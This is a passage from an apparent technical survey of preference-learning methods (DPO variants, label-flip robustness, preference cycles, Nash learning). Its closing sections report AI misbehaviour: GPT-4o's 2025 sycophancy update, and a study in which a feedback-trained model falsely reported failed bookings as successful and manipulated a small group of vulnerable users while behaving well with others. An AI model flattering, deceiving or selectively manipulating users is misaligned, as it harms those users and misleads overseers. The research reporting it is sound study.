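Findings on how much flipped labels matter vary widely. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10 per cent increase in flipped labels can lower the win rate by 30 per cent. But Im and Li find cases in which a large share of flipped labels does almost no damage, and they explain why the effect varies.

They study how often a trained model misranks new pairs after a limited number of updates, before it can memorise individual labels. In their setup, each prompt belongs to one of two groups with opposite preferences, and the model's internal vectors for each group cluster around a direction. Early updates follow the average label in each group. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, each flipped label cancels a correct one, leaving 1 − 2ε of the signal. Whether that is enough to rank new pairs correctly depends on how far apart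 the two directions are, how tightly the vectors cluster, and how many pairs there are.

Given sufficient separation, the theorem guarantees a very low error rate as long as

ε ≤ ½ − c × [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N/N)

where N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly the vectors cluster, and c is a constant. The factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 for tight clusters with γ = 2, and 17 for loose ones with γ = 1/8. Loose clusters therefore need roughly 70 times as many pairs to tolerate the same flip rate. When ε reaches one half, the labels contain no information and the model is right half the time. Just below one half, accuracy changes almost in a straight line with ε. The number of pairs needed again grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the factor that Chowdhury and colleagues found for robust DPO.

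Im and Li tested these predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about an AI's behaviour, with 0 to 50 per cent of the labels flipped in five-point steps. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). The model separated the acausal-trade statements far better, with a distance of 18.3 between the average vectors, compared with 5.1 for the safety statements. Its accuracy on the acausal-trade set stayed high up to a larger flip rate, whereas its accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall almost linearly. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all followed this pattern.

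Separation depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model separated both sets better and tolerated more flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both. Beyond a certain distance, further separation brought little benefit. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-aware method if it is poor.

These experiments tested how well the policy ranked answers, not the quality of the text it would write. The guarantee also covers only early training. With longer training, memorised errors can begin to outweigh what the policy learns from correct labels, even on well-separated data.

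### Fixed and pair-specific margins

A fixed margin does more harm on a flipped pair than on a correct one, because the flipped pair's target is on the wrong side of zero. Suppose enough clean labels would give a pair a βh of 1 in favour of answer A, and the loss has a margin of 3. If the label is correct, the target is 2 too high. If it is flipped, training moves the gap towards 3 in favour of answer B, which is 4 away from the right value. Plain DPO pushes less once the policy starts to prefer B. At a gap of 1 in B's favour, its push is 0.27, compared with 0.88 with the margin. The problem is worst for close calls, because their true gap is small and raters mislabel them most often.

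The margin also strengthens the push from correct labels, so it need not do harm early in training. It does harm when the policy has enough capacity, and makes enough passes through the data, to fit individual flipped pairs.

Xu and colleagues' results for SimPO, which has a fixed margin, are mixed. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, SimPO and DPO both won about 63 per cent of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B. With 40 per cent flipped, SimPO fell to 39 per cent and DPO to 56. For Mistral 7B, SimPO did better, winning 45 per cent to DPO's 35. SimPO also lacks a reference model and divides by answer length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the margin.

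A smaller margin on doubtful pairs would avoid the problem if the program could identify those pairs. γ-PO, by Sun and colleagues, gives each pair its own margin and adjusts it during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared γ-PO with plain DPO on 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. γ-PO won 49.7 per cent of the time on average, and its worst result was 42.5 per cent, the highest worst result among the six methods tested. It therefore did little harm but also brought little benefit.

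### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Reweighting methods keep the labels but reduce the influence of pairs that look unreliable. For random flips, Zhu and colleagues show that this brings the average update closer to the clean one when the flip rate ε exceeds the average value of σ(−βh) on correctly labelled pairs. That value is 0.5 at the start of training, so the condition fails at any flip rate below one half, and down-weighting removes more good information than bad. If every pair had the same gap, the condition at ε = 0.2 would hold once βh passed 1.39, the point where the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance.

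Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for data that differ from the training set, and gives each pair a single weight according to its apparent reliability. DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose, prepares only for errors in the preferences and treats the prompts and answers as reliable. It starts from an estimate q of the share of raters who prefer an answer, and allows an adversary to move that share by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the adversary's strength. Since the losses for a label and its reverse differ by βh, the result is

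loss = average DPO loss at q + √(ρq(1 − q)) × |βh|

as long as the shifted share stays between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest when opinion is evenly divided. With ρ = 0.1, a pair on which 80 per cent agree settles at a βh of 0.72 instead of 1.39, and a pair with less than about 65 per cent agreement settles at zero.

When each pair has only one label, q is 1 and the penalty disappears, which makes DPO-PRO the same as plain DPO. This is the most common case, and DPO-PRO offers no protection in it unless the developer adds an assumed error rate. To have an effect, the method needs several votes per pair, scores from a reward model, or smoothed labels.

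In tests with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, Kim, Verma and colleagues took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed in the reverse preference at a rate of 30 or 60 per cent. The table shows how often the policy's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer according to that reward model.

| Method | No added noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
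| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

With 30 per cent of labels wrong, Dr. DPO did best and both versions of DPO-PRO fell below plain DPO, although the paper's summary describes DPO-PRO as ahead at every noise level. GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, ranked the methods in the same order. DPO-PRO's clear lead at 60 per cent is hard to interpret, because most labels are then wrong and a method that learns less from them should do less damage.

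The same team also trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a public health programme. With 30 per cent noise, DPO-PRO won 64 per cent of comparisons, Dr. DPO 55 and plain DPO 45. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35 per cent and plain DPO 55. Adding noise should not raise a method's win rate by 29 points, so these results probably vary a good deal between runs.

Qu and colleagues learn the weights. In their analysis, weighting the two possible labels on a pair differently shifts the best βh by the log of the ratio of the weights, so the right ratio would exactly cancel the effect of flips. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, labels for y_w need 1.9 times the weight of labels against it. Since nobody knows p, a small network chooses the weights from the policy's own implicit rewards. It learns to keep the policy's preferences stable when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. This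 needs no trusted labels, but stable preferences can still be wrong. Qu and colleagues report improvements over several DPO variants on summaries and dialogue, mainly at medium and high rates of random flips.

### Estimating which labels are flipped

A program can go further and estimate the chance that each particular label is flipped. Xu and colleagues do this in flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which predicts a flip probability ε_x for each pair from the answers' lengths, how readily the policy would write them, and the policy's implicit rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label:

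loss = −log[(1 − ε_x) σ(βh) + ε_x σ(−βh)]

This differs from smoothing, which averages the two losses instead of the two probabilities. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded answer when the flip probability is 0.2.

| Loss | Policy contradicts the label (βh = −3) | Undecided (βh = 0) | Policy agrees (βh = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
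| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| FA-DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

FA-DPO is the only method that nearly ignores a label when the policy strongly contradicts it. This protects the policy from wrong labels but also makes it harder for correct labels to fix the policy's mistakes. When ε_x rises above one half, the update changes sign and the policy learns the opposite of the label.

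When the policy disagrees with a label, the labels alone cannot show which is wrong, because replacing every ε_x by 1 − ε_x and reversing all the policy's preferences leaves the loss unchanged. Xu and colleagues resolve this by first training the flip predictor against the policy's early judgements, before the policy has memorised errors. With 20 per cent of HH_Golden's labels flipped, this warm-up raised the win rate in one setting from 53 to 83 per cent.

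With 40 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, FA-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons with the starting model for Llama 3.1 8B and 59.0 per cent for Mistral 7B. The best competing methods reached 56.1 and 45.0 per cent. On the original labels, FA-DPO matched plain DPO in a test with Pythia 1B. However, the simulation suited FA-DPO because the researchers used a logistic model to choose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO's predictor is also a logistic model based on the same kinds of features. They restricted the predictor to length, which makes the match less exact, but real annotators' mistakes may depend on things that none of these features measure.

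PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) sorts pairs into three states: correct, flipped and tied. It computes how far each pair's βh lies from the recent average, in standard deviations, and calls this z. The weights of the three states are proportional to

correct: a e^(z/τ₁), flipped: b e^(−z/τ₁), tied: c e^(−|z|/τ₂)

where a, b and c are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the evidence takes over. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that keeps the gap small. The program uses plain DPO for the first part of training, and afterwards applies corrections only in so far as one state clearly dominates.

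Because z is relative to the average, the method can reverse a label that matches the policy's preference. Suppose recent values of βh average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a βh of 0.5. Then z is −1.5, and with equal starting weights and τ₁ = τ₂ = 1 the flipped state gets 91 per cent of the weight. Measured weights are consistent with this tendency. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels, the flipped state received 27 per cent of the total weight, and when they flipped 30 per cent, it received 47 per cent. Errors already in UltraFeedback account for some of the excess over the share of labels flipped, and Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

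The flip weights help identify wrong labels. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73 per cent of the time. Removing the flipped state from the method reduced its average win rate from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tied state reduced it by only 1.4 points.

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on randomly flipped labels and compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A large reward model scored both models' answers to the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark.

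| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

RE-PO also estimates the probability that a label is flipped and reweights the two directions accordingly, so relabelling does not guarantee a good result. PLC-DPO appears to improve at 20 per cent, but this may be noise, since the standard error is about 5 points. It also won 66.9 per cent of comparisons on this benchmark when trained on the original labels, so a large part of its lead comes from something other than handling the added flips. Over all 57 combinations, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5 per cent against 55.5 for the next best method, but its worst result was 41.2.

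Any method that uses the policy's own preferences to judge labels risks reinforcing the policy's mistakes. If the policy has learned from early batches to prefer longer answers, correct labels that favour short answers will look flipped. Freezing the weights during each update and delaying corrections reduce this risk but cannot remove it. A small set of carefully checked human labels would show whether the reversed labels were wrong.

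### Reweighting individual tokens

A worse answer may still contain good sentences, so Zhu and colleagues adjust the weight of each token instead of each pair. PORT ranks every token in a batch by the probability the policy assigns to it. It then compares the tokens at the same position in the two answers:

weight = γ exp[−ρ × (rank of rejected token − rank of preferred token)]

The ranks run from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for tokens that are more natural under the policy. When the rejected token ranks much higher than the preferred one, that position gets less weight because its label may be wrong. With the paper's settings of γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, a rejected token at rank 0.9 and a preferred token at rank 0.2 give a weight of 1.22. Swapping the ranks raises the weight to 1.85.

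According to the theory, tokens should get less weight where a flip is likely and the gradient is large. The difference in ranks is an easy-to-compute but rough proxy for the product of flip probability and gradient size, with a correlation of 0.45 over 8,752 tokens. Comparing tokens by position is also crude, because two answers rarely make the same point at the same place.

With 30 per cent of AlpacaFarm's labels flipped at random, Llama 2 7B reached a win rate of 67.6 per cent with PORT, compared with 56.8 with plain DPO, 61.6 with Dr. DPO and 64.8 with a method that selects which pairs to train on. For Qwen3 4B, PORT and the selection method both reached about 54 per cent, compared with 46 for plain DPO. Some of the gain may come from a larger effective β, because PORT's token weights centre on 1.5 rather than 1, and multiplying every token's weight by 1.5 is the same as raising β by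 half. A comparison with DPO at that larger β would show how much the differences between token weights contribute.

PORT's tests on HH-RLHF also compare random label flips with flips concentrated on close calls, both at an overall rate of 40 per cent. With random flips, a safety classifier accepted 53 per cent of PORT's answers, 48 per cent of Dr. DPO's and 38 per cent of plain DPO's. With flips concentrated on close calls, PORT and Dr. DPO each fell four points, while plain DPO stayed at 38 per cent. Both methods still beat plain DPO, but by less when the errors were on close calls, where human raters are more likely to make them.

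## When human preferences contradict one another

Raters' preferences can conflict even when every rater reports them correctly. When they do, no single set of scores fits them all, and collecting more labels does not help.

### Preferences in a circle

Suppose most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer one score, so the three gaps are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A). Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the gaps always add up to zero. If every gap were at least some positive margin m, they would add up to at least 3m, so no set of scores can meet that margin on all three pairs.

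The hinge loss on a pair is max(0, m − gap), which is never less than m − gap. Adding the three pairs gives

total loss ≥ 3m − (sum of the gaps) = 3m

so the average loss never falls below m per pair. Giving all three answers the same score already reaches this minimum. A million more labels in the same proportions would not lower it, and a larger margin would raise it. The same proof works for a cycle of any length.

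The logistic loss is convex and the three gaps average zero, so the average loss over the three pairs also cannot fall below the loss at a gap of zero. This minimum is 0.69 without a margin, 1.31 with m = 1 and 3.05 with m = 3, and only equal scores reach it. DPO has the same limit, because its three log-ratio gaps also sum to zero. With equal scores, KL-penalised training leaves the three answers in the same proportions as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

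A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 40 per cent rank them C, A, B. The table compares their votes with the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of labels for each pair.

| Comparison | People who agree (%) | Model's prediction (%) |
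|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80 | 63 |
| B over C | 60 | 43 |
| C over A | 60 | 43 |

The reward model reverses two of the three majority preferences. It gives A the highest score, although 60 per cent of people prefer C to A. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy gives A 43 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 93 per cent at β = 0.1. The KL penalty limits how far the policy follows the misleading scores but doesn't correct them.

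### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The result assumes no ties and holds for any rule that connects scores to votes, including the Bradley–Terry rule. They also show that any longer cycle includes three answers that themselves form a cycle.

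With three answers, there are six possible rankings. If the share of people holding each ranking is chosen at random, a cycle appears about 6 per cent of the time. Cycles become more likely as the number of answers, n, grows. For three or more labellers who rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound when some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity are limited. In that model each answer has a weight λ, and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight.

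They conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences, but the second bound supports this less strongly than it seems to. In their model, a labeller ranks answer i above answer j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry rule with scores of log λ. The population as a whole therefore has no cycle when the weights differ. The cycles appear in the majority votes of a panel of fixed size, and for a given set of answers a large enough panel would almost certainly remove them. In the 40–20–40 population, however, adding labellers doesn't remove the cycle. Researchers have found real cycles in other settings, but these theorems don't show how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles.

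Contradictions may appear among the training pairs that a reward model still ranks wrongly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of them, including 8 per cent that it had ranked correctly before training on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the answers separately, agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34 per cent of those it ranked wrongly both times. This suggests ambiguous or mistaken labels more than preference cycles, although raters whose values differ from those of both models could produce the same pattern.

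### One score for two groups

Disagreement can cause trouble even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer answer A and 40 per cent always prefer answer B. The pooled labels give a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which represents a mild preference for A that neither group holds. The same labels could come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60 per cent of the time. Either answer would suit that population, but in the divided one each answer disappoints a large group. Collecting more pooled labels would estimate the 60 per cent more precisely without showing which population produced them.

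Training can then turn this mild preference into a strong one. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than B by 1.5^(1/β), so the share of A depends on both β and the reference model:

| Reference model's share of A (%) | Policy's share at β = 1 (%) | At β = 0.5 (%) | At β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 87 |
| 50 | 60 | 69 | 98 |
| 90 | 93 | 95 | 99.8 |

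Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority answers preference collapse. It can happen even when the reward model predicts people's votes perfectly. At β = 1, the policy matches the 60/40 split only if the reference model gives A and B equally often. Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues show that other divergences in the same family have this problem too. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but training still moves the policy towards a biased target.

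To test how uneven reference models are, they sampled two answers to each prompt, one from Llama 2 7B and one from a smaller model. Of the probability assigned to the two answers, the reference model usually put almost all on one, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. This makes the test weak evidence about opinions, because even a common view can be worded in countless ways, each of which can be improbable. They also cite more direct evidence from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often assign the dominant opinion a probability of over 99 per cent.

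### Matching the split

To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues look for a function R of the policy's probability that, when added to the reward, makes the policy match people's preferences. They show that R must satisfy

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

and that the solution is −log π, apart from terms that don't change the best policy. This gives the entropy objective that Çağatan and Akgün found prone to overoptimisation, with the bonus weight fixed at 1. Each answer's probability is then proportional to e^(r(y)), so with a reward gap of 0.41 the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

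But without a reference model, the policy can produce nonsense. Suppose A and B have rewards of 0.41 and 0, and a million meaningless strings each have a reward of −10. Each string is very unlikely, but together they get 95 per cent of the probability. This problem appeared in the experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose perplexity (the inverse of a typical token's probability) was about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with the matching regulariser. For Llama 2 7B, it rose only from 5.5 to 7.2.

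Xiao and colleagues therefore use the matching term only where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold α, and keep the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The KL penalty suppresses improbable text, but also any minority answer below the threshold. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B at β = 1. Mismatch is the average KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's relative preferences over two sampled answers.

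| Regulariser | Mismatch (nats) | Perplexity | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |

At α = 0.3 the mismatch falls by about 30 per cent, but answers become more than twice as long. The match is still poor, given that a policy that always gave A in the 60/40 example would have a mismatch of only 0.51. The measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it doesn't show whether people found the answers more representative.

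Matching the split in preferences suits only questions without a single right answer, as the method's developers acknowledge. Even on matters of taste, it can give fewer people the answer they want. If 60 per cent of users prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, a policy that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent of them. A policy that gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent.

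### Optimising the chance of winning

Some methods replace the score with the probability that one answer beats another. IPO, for example, uses each answer's average chance of beating a fixed opponent. These averages rank the answers even when preferences are circular, but the ranking depends on the opponent. In the 40–20–40 population, if the opponent gives A, B and C equally often, A wins 57 per cent of the time, C 50 and B 43. If the opponent always gives A, C does best, winning 60 per cent of the time.

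Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind, lets the opponent adapt. A network learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and two policies compete:

max over π, min over π′ { P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) }

Here τ is the penalty strength for both policies. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can do better by changing alone. Without the KL terms, the solution in the 40–20–40 population gives A 20 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 60 per cent. Every answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture. The proportions need not match the group sizes, and C's share is larger than the 40 per cent of people who rank it first.

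Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium consists of a single answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. If the only answers are A and B and 60% of people prefer A, the policy always gives A. Liu and colleagues also prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and almost as fast as 1/n with large panels. This result relies on the same fixed panel as their result on cycles, so the panel's majority vote may lack a winner even if the whole population has one.

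When one answer beats every other by majority vote, Nash learning selects it, but a reward model may not. In one example, two labellers rank the answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both rivals by three votes to two, yet A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because all five labellers prefer A to B. It is debatable which choice is better, since all five labellers put A first or second, while two put C last.

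Their analysis sets τ close to zero. With a larger τ, the equilibrium is

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(P(y beats π)/τ) / Z

In the 60/40 case, A's chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than B's, so the policy's odds of giving A rather than B equal the reference model's odds times e^(0.1/τ). If the reference model gives both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the policy gives A 73 per cent of the time. The KL penalty therefore keeps a minority answer in use, provided the reference model already gives it.

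### Separate scores for each group

Another approach is to learn a separate reward r_k for each group of raters, along with the group's share of the population, w_k:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = Σ w_k σ(r_k(y_w) − r_k(y_l))

Xiao and colleagues cite several efforts to address conflicting human preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of representing diverse preferences with a single reward. Wang and colleagues trained models with several reward objectives to serve users who want different things.

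A single label from each rater is often too little to identify the groups. In the 60/40 example, it can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Asking each rater to compare the same two answers twice would reveal the difference. Raters with firm preferences would repeat their choice, while indifferent raters who choose at random would repeat it only 52 per cent of the time. Datasets therefore need several labels from each person and a record of who gave them.

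The developer still has to decide whether to train a single policy, which could maximise the average score or protect the worst-off group, or a separate policy for each group. The same KL penalty may restrict some groups' policies more than others. Suppose the reference model gives the majority's preferred answer 99 per cent of the time and the minority's 1 per cent, and each group's reward is 3 higher for its own preferred answer. At β = 1, the majority's policy gives its preferred answer 99.95 per cent of the time, while the minority's policy does so only 17 per cent of the time.

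### Fine-tuning with the wrong preference model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple reward model and use a more flexible one to reduce noise. The flexible model predicts people's choices without having to give each answer a score, so it can represent cycles. The corrected loss is

loss = loss on the human labels − expected loss on the same pairs + expected loss on new pairs from the reference model

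where the flexible model supplies the probabilities for both expected losses. If the reference model wrote the labelled answers, the two extra terms cancel on average, but on any particular set of labels they remove some of the noise.

For a large number of labels, Ye and colleagues show that the policy's expected loss of reward is approximately

loss from the wrong preference model + loss from noise in the estimates

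The method reduces only the loss from noise. Suppose the wrong preference model lowers reward by 0.10 and noise lowers it by another 0.08. Halving the loss from noise reduces the total loss from 0.18 to 0.14. Collecting a hundred times as many labels would reduce the total to about 0.101, and no amount of data would bring it below 0.10. If the simple preference model is correct, the method doesn't improve results for large samples.

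On HH-RLHF, evaluators preferred the method's responses to those of the baselines 77 to 81 per cent of the time. The reference model generates the new pairs and anchors the usual KL penalty during policy training. The penalty can restrict how far the policy follows a badly fitted reward, but it doesn't change the limit that the wrong preference model imposes on the estimate.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, assume that a true reward exists but don't assume a specific formula that turns reward gaps into votes. They criticise Nash learning for assuming almost no connection between preferences and rewards, since the policy that people choose most often may not have the highest reward. Their algorithm shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and asks people to compare batches of results from before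 and after the shift. Training continues in that direction if the new results usually win and goes the opposite way otherwise, so the algorithm uses only the sign of the difference in reward.

This method avoids errors from using the wrong formula for votes, but it doesn't resolve cycles, because no single reward can represent cyclic preferences. Part of the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of batches compared, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many batches. The method is guaranteed only to converge to a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one. This guarantee doesn't require a KL penalty, so a developer who wanted to keep the policy near a reference model would have to add one.

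### Feedback that favours flattery

Even when people agree with one another, their preferences can bias training. One well-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces it to pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the learned reward favours agreement whenever the log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average.

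Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

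The KL penalty slows this increase. If the reference model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time and agreement adds 1 to the reward, the best policy agrees 29 per cent of the time at β = 2 and 65 per cent at β = 0.5. The paper also derives the smallest correction that would prevent any increase:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ for answers that agree with the false claim, where λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

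Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example, λ is 1 and the policy goes back to agreeing 20 per cent of the time. The correction doesn't reduce sycophancy below the reference model's level. The researchers didn't train a model with it. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool.

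### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it became clear that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment separating the effects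 of the changes.

A small change in the weight of user ratings can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 1.5 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer's total is 0.25 lower if the ratings have a weight of 0.5, and 0.5 higher if they have a weight of 1. At β = 0.1, the first weight multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by 0.08, and the second multiplies them by 148.

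The tests before release did not catch the problem. The new model generally scored well on test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could have the same bias as the reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said that training had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to personalise the model.

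### Training on users who can be manipulated

Personalisation is risky because a model that can tell users apart can also learn which of them reward bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings of its latest conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual ratings instead of paired comparisons and, like DPO, measures drift from a reference model.

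When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use and violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded. They couldn't see the error, so they rated the answer highly.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. This change would barely raise the average KL divergence. If the policy always gives a vulnerable user a harmful answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 times, the divergence for that user is 6.9 nats, but the average over all users is only 0.14 nats.

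Adding safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make them seem safer than they were. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

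The experiments show that a small group of users who reward manipulation can be enough for a model to learn it, when the model can tell who belongs to the group. They don't measure how often real users would reward manipulation, because the simulated users were language models and the researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. In that setting, users act on harmful advice and then rate the conversation.

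### Staying near the wrong feedback

If human ratings are biased, methods that keep the policy close to them make the policy worse. Suppose honest criticism is more useful than flattery, but users prefer it only 40 per cent of the time, while an AI judge prefers it 70 per cent of the time. Debiased DPO would treat the 30-point difference as the judge's error and lower the share favouring criticism to 40 per cent. Training would then favour flattery, even though the uncorrected judge favoured the better answer. More human labels would make this harmful correction more precise.

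Margins and likelihood terms also reinforce whatever the raters favour, and treating dissenting labels as accidentally flipped would remove some of the evidence against flattery. Correcting a bias towards flattery requires evidence from outside those ratings, such as factual checks, expert review or measures of how users fare over time.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, so it can still help, but only if that model is less sycophantic than the answers raters prefer. In the earlier example, one round of training at β = 0.5 raised agreement with a false claim from 20 to 65 per cent. If the developer then makes that policy the new reference model and trains again with the same reward and β, agreement rises to 93 per cent.
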